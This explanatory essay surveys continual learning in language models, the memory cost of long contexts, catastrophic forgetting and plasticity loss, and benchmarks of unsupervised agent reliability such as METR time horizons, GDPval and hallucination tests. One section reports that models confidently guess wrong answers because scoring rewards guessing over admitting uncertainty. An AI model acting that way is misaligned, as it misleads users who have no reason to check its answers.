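A model can learn a surprising amount without changing its weights. When Patel wrote an essay with one, the first few paragraphs it suggested were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it his versions, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. This is called in-context learning, and it works just as well for a new file format or an invented word. But the model lost everything it had learned about Patel's taste when the session ended.

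*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in the AGI Score, which reflects the same limitation.

In-context learning can also fail before a session ends. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes cases in which the relevant evidence is in the context window but the model doesn't carry it forward reliably enough to affect its answer. Behrouz and colleagues hid a long random identifier in irrelevant text and asked a small transformer to find it. The model succeeded 78% of the time in 4,000 tokens of text but only 41% in 16,000. Current commercial models do much better on such simple searches, but fitting a document in the context window still doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

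### What a long context costs

Why not give the model a context window large enough for six months of work? The main obstacle is the cost. For every token, a transformer computes two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value. Attention compares the current token with the earlier keys to decide how much each earlier token matters, then mixes in their values accordingly. The software stores these lists so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and the memory for each token is:

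$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 counts the key and the value. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side within a layer. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, on which Centaur was built, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and typically uses 2 bytes per number:

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.33 \text{ MB}$$

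A million tokens would therefore take about 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's weights take. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each long conversation needs its own keys and values. Llama's window is limited to about 128,000 tokens, which take about 42 GB.

Engineers have several ways to reduce this, and Llama's design already includes the first one in the table:

| Technique | How it saves memory | A million tokens in this example |
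|---|---|---|
| None | Each of the 64 attention heads has its own keys and values | 2,600 GB |
| Grouped-query attention | Eight heads share each set of keys and values | 330 GB |
| Quantisation, added to sharing | Each number takes 1 byte instead of 2 | 164 GB |
| Latent attention, with the sizes in DeepSeek-V3 | Each layer stores one compressed list per token | 92 GB |
| Sliding window in three layers out of four, added to sharing | Those layers keep only the last 8,000 or so tokens | 84 GB |
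| Recurrent layers, such as Mamba 2 | The network folds all earlier text into a state of fixed size | Does not grow with the text |

Long contexts also slow a model down. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that full attention has to scan the keys and values of all previous tokens for each new one, so every token takes longer than the one before. Recurrent layers avoid this slowdown, but the recurrent models tested in the paper made worse use of long contexts.

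Suppose the bank's new employee reads and hears 20,000 words a day. In 125 working days she takes in 2.5 million words, or about 3.3 million tokens. Llama's keys and values for that much text would fill about 1.1 terabytes, and the techniques in the table might cut this to a few hundred gigabytes. That much memory would be expensive, but not absurd for a valuable worker. The employee herself, though, forgets nearly all the words and remembers what she learned from them.

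### Notes, retrieval and summaries

A harness can do something similar. The simplest method is a file of notes that the model writes and later rereads. With retrieval, the harness searches a larger store for passages related to the current question and adds them to the context. With compaction, it replaces a long history with a summary.

These methods help. Behrouz and colleagues report a test in which models answered questions about facts scattered through very long texts. Large models without retrieval failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. A Llama model with 8 billion weights that used retrieval also got worse as the text grew, but its performance stayed roughly level beyond 256,000 tokens. Compaction and retained reasoning were among the settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

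When Patel used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, he and the agent would work out an improvement to a program together, but after compaction the agent would often undo it because the summary had left out the reason for the change. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later. Retrieval avoids some of this guesswork by keeping the original text, but the harness still has to find the right passage, and a question about a slow program may share no words with the note that explains why it is slow.

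Patel's broader objection is that a lot of what people learn can't be written down. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the instructions became.

A language model isn't a beginner at most office tasks, so a page of notes about how a particular workplace does things might be all it needs. Hospitals rely on notes in this way when one doctor hands a patient over to another, because the second doctor already knows medicine and lacks only the facts about that patient. Notes work badly when the reader lacks the skill itself, and for a model to learn a missing skill, its weights probably have to change.

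### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A language model could learn from experience if it kept training on what happens while it works, but training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose it scores the urgency of letters:

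$$\text{urgency} = w_1 \times \text{invoice} + w_2 \times \text{from abroad}$$

Each input is 1 if the description fits the letter and 0 if it doesn't. The bank wants foreign invoices to score 1 and domestic ones to score 0.

| Stage | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Foreign invoice (should be 1) | Domestic invoice (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on foreign invoices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
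| After further training on domestic invoices | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on both kinds together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the penalty on the current example. For a foreign invoice, both inputs are 1, so both weights rise equally until they add up to 1. A domestic invoice then scores 0.5, which is too high. Only $w_1$ affects that score, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0. The network now handles domestic invoices correctly but gives foreign ones only 0.5. Raising $w_2$ to 1 would fix this, but the remaining training data has no foreign invoices that would raise it.

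The last row shows that the network could hold both rules. It forgot one because it learned them one after the other. A language model has billions of weights, and each takes part in many tasks, so training it on one bank's procedures can change weights it also uses for French or algebra.

Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents this forgetting, but requires keeping the old data and paying to process it again. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that simply continuing to train on new data usually doesn't work well, because its effect is either too large or too small. The most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the network and train another from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. A cheaper method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights mattered for earlier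 tasks and penalises changes to them. However, protecting more weights leaves the network less free to learn.

People also forget, but usually gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the standard explanation. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite the others. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly, more like an artificial network. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus to feed new memories into their weights.

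Companies would have reasons to freeze the weights even if forgetting were solved. Millions of people use the same copy, so anything one customer taught it, including a mistake or a secret, could reach all the others. Giving each customer separate weights would avoid this but make the service more expensive. A model that kept changing could also start to behave differently from the version that passed its safety tests.

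### Networks can lose the ability to learn

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues studied loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

They used ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, to create a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to distinguish a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, and then classified 200 it hadn't seen. The 1,000 types make about half a million possible pairs, and the average difficulty doesn't change from task to task, so falling scores would mean that the network was learning less well. Networks initially reached up to 88% accuracy, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, the simplest kind, or worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia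 and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

The same thing happened to a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when the floor never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time.

Inside these networks, many of the neuron-like units had become inactive or had come to duplicate one another. A new network starts with small random weights, which give its units plenty of variety, and training gradually uses this variety up. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some back. It tracks how useful each unit is:

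$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $u$ is the unit's usefulness, $h$ is its current output, and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry that output to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. Occasionally, the method gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does, then protects the unit from replacement while it learns. In one experiment, the method replaced a unit in a layer of 512 about once every 200 updates.

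With this addition, networks kept learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. Ordinary training left it 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed that difference. The simulated ant also kept improving once the researchers combined the method with a slight pull of all weights towards zero. That pull alone often helped a lot, so loss of plasticity seems treatable.

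These networks were tiny compared with language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the tokens themselves. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Practice with other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, but every model eventually started to learn it more slowly. This began later in larger models:

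$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of weights, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model trains on before its learning starts to slow. For a billion weights the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which fits an earlier finding that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after about 2 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion tokens. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of roughly that size on 15 trillion tokens, so some models in use may be past the point where learning starts to slow.

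Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't prevent the problem, but their formula suggests that scale can delay it for a very long time. For a model with a trillion weights, the delay would be about 540 trillion tokens, far more than any developer is known to have used. However, this estimate extends the formula to a model 3,000 times larger than any they tested. The slowdown was also small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. For the largest language models, forgetting is probably the more urgent problem.

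### Changing the weights during use

Some researchers now let a model update some of its weights as it reads. In test-time training, the model trains on its input text, adjusting those weights to predict that text better, as in pre-training. It can then drop the older text from its attention window and rely on the information stored in the updated weights.

Tandon and colleagues found that a network needs to be trained in advance to benefit from updating its weights as it reads. In a small demonstration, they removed attention entirely, so the network could see only one token at a time. Updating an ordinarily trained network as it read barely improved its predictions. When they instead trained the starting weights so that the network would predict well after updating, it did almost as well as one with full attention.

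The full design keeps an attention window of 8,000 tokens and updates the model's weights after every 1,000 tokens. To protect earlier knowledge, it changes only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network and adds fixed layers beside them. At every context length up to 128,000 tokens, a model of this design with 3 billion weights predicted text better than one with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, it also ran 2.7 times faster.

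Tandon and colleagues deliberately gave up perfect recall by compressing a text into the model's weights. The weights keep the text's general sense but lose details, which is fine for learning a writing style but not for remembering an account number. Their method also starts each new text from the original weights, so it replaces a long context window but doesn't accumulate experience over months.

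Hope, a design by Behrouz and colleagues, comes closer to lasting memory. It has groups of weights that keep updating during use, each at its own rate. The fast groups adapt quickly but soon forget. If new material overwrites something in a fast group, a slower group, which changes less and retains more, may still hold it and can pass it back.

In one test, researchers gave a model material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages it was unlikely to know, and asked it to translate them into English. A Llama model using ordinary in-context learning coped when it learned each language separately, but did much worse when it had to learn one after the other. A version with three added levels of memory learned them one after the other and almost matched the results from learning them separately.

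Hope is weaker at exact recall. When the researchers hid several labelled facts in 16,000 tokens and asked for one of them, a version without attention found it 15% of the time, compared with 61% for a transformer. A version with attention did about as well as the transformer. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved forgetting in general, and they consider it a natural result of compressing information into limited space. The invoice network shows that a network can also forget when it has plenty of space. The largest model they tested had 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the design would work in a leading model.

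### How much data does a person need?

Even if a model could learn continually, it might learn too slowly from the few examples that a job provides. Pre-training suggests that it would. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1's pre-training used about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token:

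$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{100 \times 10^{6}} \approx 110{,}000$$

The model took in about 110,000 times as many words as the child. Reading the model's words aloud day and night, at 150 words a minute, would take about 140,000 years.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argues that a generally intelligent system should learn from far less data. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by experience, so a factor of 110,000 would greatly lower the model's score. But the model and a 13-year-old don't end up knowing the same things. The model can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, while few 13-year-olds know enough to discuss them.

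Evolution did part of a child's training, but the human genome limits how much it could pass on. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 MB, compared with 140 GB for Llama's weights. Only some of those letters affect the brain, and none can encode English vocabulary. People inherit something more like a good learning method and a useful starting structure than a finished pre-training run. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that method and structure, which may explain why engineers haven't matched them, but the gap in learning ability is still real.

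Children also see, hear and touch. LeCun has estimated that about $10^{14}$ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, which is comparable to the amount of text used to train a large model. However, children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so sight can't account for most of children's advantage.

For AGI, it is more relevant to compare how an educated adult and a pre-trained model handle something new. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is no longer true everywhere. GPT-6 Astra, when its reasoning was retained, mastered most levels of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person. But those games give clear feedback within minutes, whereas a support worker may have to learn from a customer who never calls again.

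### Learning from one's own experience

Sutton thinks the field is wrong about continual learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own actions and the results instead of from human-written text. Sutton considers having a goal as central to intelligence as learning, and he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

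Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. No amount of advance training can cover it, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations wherever it is. For the same reason, they consider it a big mistake to train on artificial data. For example, no training set includes the habits of the bank support worker's manager or last Tuesday's software fault.

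The argument gives a strong reason to think that training in advance can't be enough, but it doesn't show that a model's mistakes have to be corrected by changing its weights. An agent that keeps good notes also updates its picture of the world. Reinforcement learning already lets language models learn from the results of their own actions, though developers choose the tasks and stop the training before release.

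Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments don't establish this. The ImageNet test didn't measure whether the networks remembered earlier pairs, and in the test with 100 kinds of object, the researchers kept training the networks on the old kinds to separate plasticity from forgetting. Oak Lab has not yet built the mind it is aiming for, which would have a trillion weights and run on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

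In a March 2026 paper, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik propose combining two kinds of learning, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. Learning by observation, such as from text and images, handles large amounts of data well but can't separate cause from correlation. Learning by action can discover new solutions but needs a great many attempts. A third component would decide when to use each, which human engineers do in current systems.

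### Will long contexts and notes be enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In the optimistic case, models keep getting better at using long contexts, harnesses store better notes, and regular retraining adds whatever is widely useful. Together these might do the same job as human memory, though none of them resembles it individually.

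In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because they could do many subtasks but couldn't build up an understanding of a particular workplace. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In a later post, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

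Training in skills such as Excel would still help a model that could learn on the job, because the model would be more useful on its first day. People also go to school before they start work. However, the companies' spending on this training does suggest that they don't expect learning on the job to replace it soon.

People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. In software, nearly everything that matters is already text. An agent can reread the code, the tests and the history of changes, and a failed test shows at once when it has forgotten something. Patel concedes that summaries work better in software than elsewhere. An editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy is much harder to store in a file. Long contexts and notes may therefore be enough for some jobs well before they are enough for most, and success in programming is a poor guide to how soon they will be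 enough for most jobs.

A direct test would give a model and a newly hired person the same job for six months, with the same feedback, and compare how much each improved, which matters more here than how well each started. Most published results instead cover single documents, short series of tasks, or games that end within an hour.

In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought matching people might take another five to ten years. He thinks the stakes are unusually high because models can be copied. A bank has to train each new employee separately, but if one copy of a model could learn the job, every other copy could have what it learned.

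## Can language models do long work reliably without supervision?

Even a model that remembered everything about its job would need supervision if it made mistakes it didn't notice. Small error rates add up over a long task, as they did over the 255 moves of the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi. If a single mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$:

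| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

This calculation ignores agents' ability to notice and repair mistakes. A programming agent, for example, can run tests, see one fail and correct the faulty line. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

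An agent can repair a mistake only if something reveals it and it can still be undone. A failed test reveals a fault in a program, but nothing flags a wrong figure in a market report, and nobody can unsend an email. Mistakes also aren't independent of each other. An agent that misunderstands the request at the third step of a 100-step task may carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still produce something useless. Researchers therefore have to measure how far agents can work alone.

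### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, rather than by the number of steps. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks with the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task.

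An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$P(t)$ is the predicted chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

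GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17.4 hours in April 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file. That is a 300-fold increase in about three years, or a doubling every 136 days. METR's own fit to the models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days.

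The estimated rate depends on the tasks and the starting year. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate was 89 days for models from 2024 onwards and 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth in horizons easier to achieve than the more recent growth.

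### From 50% to 80% reliability

Success half the time is a low standard for work that nobody will check, so METR also calculates 80% horizons. If failures came at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour of task length, the chance of success would be $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this to 50% and then to 80% gives the ratio between the two horizons:

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32$$

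The measured ratios are lower for every model in Metavert's table:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

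These ratios are uncertain. On the older set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. In March, METR (2026) estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but every ratio in the table would still be under 0.32.

A low ratio means that agents fail at some fairly short tasks and succeed at some very long ones, so a task's length only partly determines whether they succeed. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

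That pattern limits how much a user can gain by trying again. If every task had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, the figure is 62.5%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 67%. But a user who learns which kinds of task the agent always gets right can hand those over with some confidence.

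For most practical purposes, the 80% horizon is more useful. Suppose someone gives Mythos Preview a three-hour task that it has a 20% chance of failing, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the result is wrong. She spends $0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.1$ hours on average instead of 3. For a 17-hour task with a 50% chance of failure and a two-hour check, she spends $2 + 0.5 \times 17 = 10.5$ hours on average instead of 17. The agent saves her a lot of time in both cases, but she has to check its work. Otherwise, she would pass on a bad result for one in five of the shorter tasks and half of the longer ones.

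Some work needs a much higher success rate. The curve that passes through Mythos Preview's two horizons predicts 99% success only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. This figure is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The figure still shows that being able to do a two-day task is very different from being able to do it without supervision.

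### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to double the previous record in two months, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the measurement was too noisy to show whether progress had sped up. METR's David Rein also described such results as extremely noisy.

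METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges most of these differences from real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also says its two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, and that someone familiar with the project would be faster. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because horizons are still useful for ranking models and tracking their improvement on a large class of programming work. But a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a model can do a day and a half of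 an experienced employee's work.

On 20 November, METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from MIT Technology Review. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

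Language models are improving at judgement too. A year ago, METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar". It now rates those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". However, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like this to remain difficult to establish. Programmers can run a test suite thousands of times a day, but there is no comparable way to check whether a research plan was good.

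### Tests closer to real jobs

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 professional workflows on a desktop computer. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours. The agent must carry information between applications, work from realistic files and earlier records, and keep going until the final product is complete. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure the test examines: losing track of a constraint or an intermediate result, overlooking something the screen doesn't show, and failing to verify the work.

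The benchmark reports full completion, which counts only workflows with a final score of 1, and partial credit, which averages the detailed scores across all 108 workflows (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026). If each workflow has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, its average partial credit is 90%, but it fully completes only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the workflows. Full completion is the better guide to unsupervised work, because a payroll file with nine correct salaries out of ten still needs somebody to find the wrong one.

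The harness matters here too. Most of the official baselines only click and type, but *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets the agent run text commands, which are often quicker and less error-prone. It also used one model as the agent, the simulated user who answers the agent's questions, and part of the evaluator, which makes its scores hard to compare with others.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, compares AI models with paid professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 reached 71% that December.

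The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including product animations, architectural drawings and games. The original freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

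GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in roughly 40% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. GDPval's tasks are shorter, come with all the necessary material and mostly produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects are longer and often require an agent to inspect video, sound or three-dimensional models for faults. Both results come from AI models that are now about a year old, so they are weak evidence about current ones. But the gap between them shows that claims about "real jobs" depend heavily on which parts of a job the test includes.

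### Invented facts

When an agent confidently states an invented fact, known as a hallucination, its user has no reason to check it. How often a model hallucinates depends on the questions and on how often it declines to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 difficult factual questions. Its hallucination rate counts only the questions a model didn't get right, and is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right, the best result at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. It answered about 41% of all the questions wrongly ($0.88 \times 47$).

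The tendency to guess comes partly from how developers score models. OpenAI researchers, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), compared two small models on another set of hard questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by correct answers, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only raise the score.

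These rates come from deliberately difficult questions that models had to answer from memory. Errors are much rarer in ordinary use, especially when a model can search for the answer, and newer models may well do better. For long work, a model's ability to detect its own uncertainty matters most. An agent that looks up a doubtful figure instead of guessing can prevent an error from spreading through the rest of the task.

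### How much AI research do models do?

AI research is the long job with the most detailed data, because AI companies can watch their own models at work every day. Most of this data comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives success rates for the company's internal agents. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads", still under human supervision. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work.

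| Measure | Earlier | Latest (2026) | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that OpenAI's agents complete alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | OpenAI |
| The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
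| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's test scores | 1 (before October 2025) | 1.9 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

OpenAI reports that its agents fail about two-thirds of the time on tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so the "intern" needs close supervision even on tasks shorter than those in its definition. Success also varies by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks employees give the agents.

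The agents are still clearly useful. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. But according to the Russian report, post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. A pre-training researcher, however, said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

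In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data like this that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons he infers from a general capability index are several hours long, or 41 and 33 times as long as these.

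Part of the gap comes from measuring task length by different people's working speed. Naam himself mentions estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so a task that METR counts as three hours might take an insider 18 minutes. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the models differ. The company figures are still the better guide to handing over real work, because they are based on tasks employees actually have.

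METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, according to the report quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors). METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but this doesn't show that models can work unsupervised. Staff told METR that the models contributed mainly as assistants, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. Employees may have exaggerated their gains, and faster staff may still have to wait for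 experiments to finish.

The causes are also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it depends on.

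In two independent tests, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit METR's finding that agents' judgement lags behind their programming.

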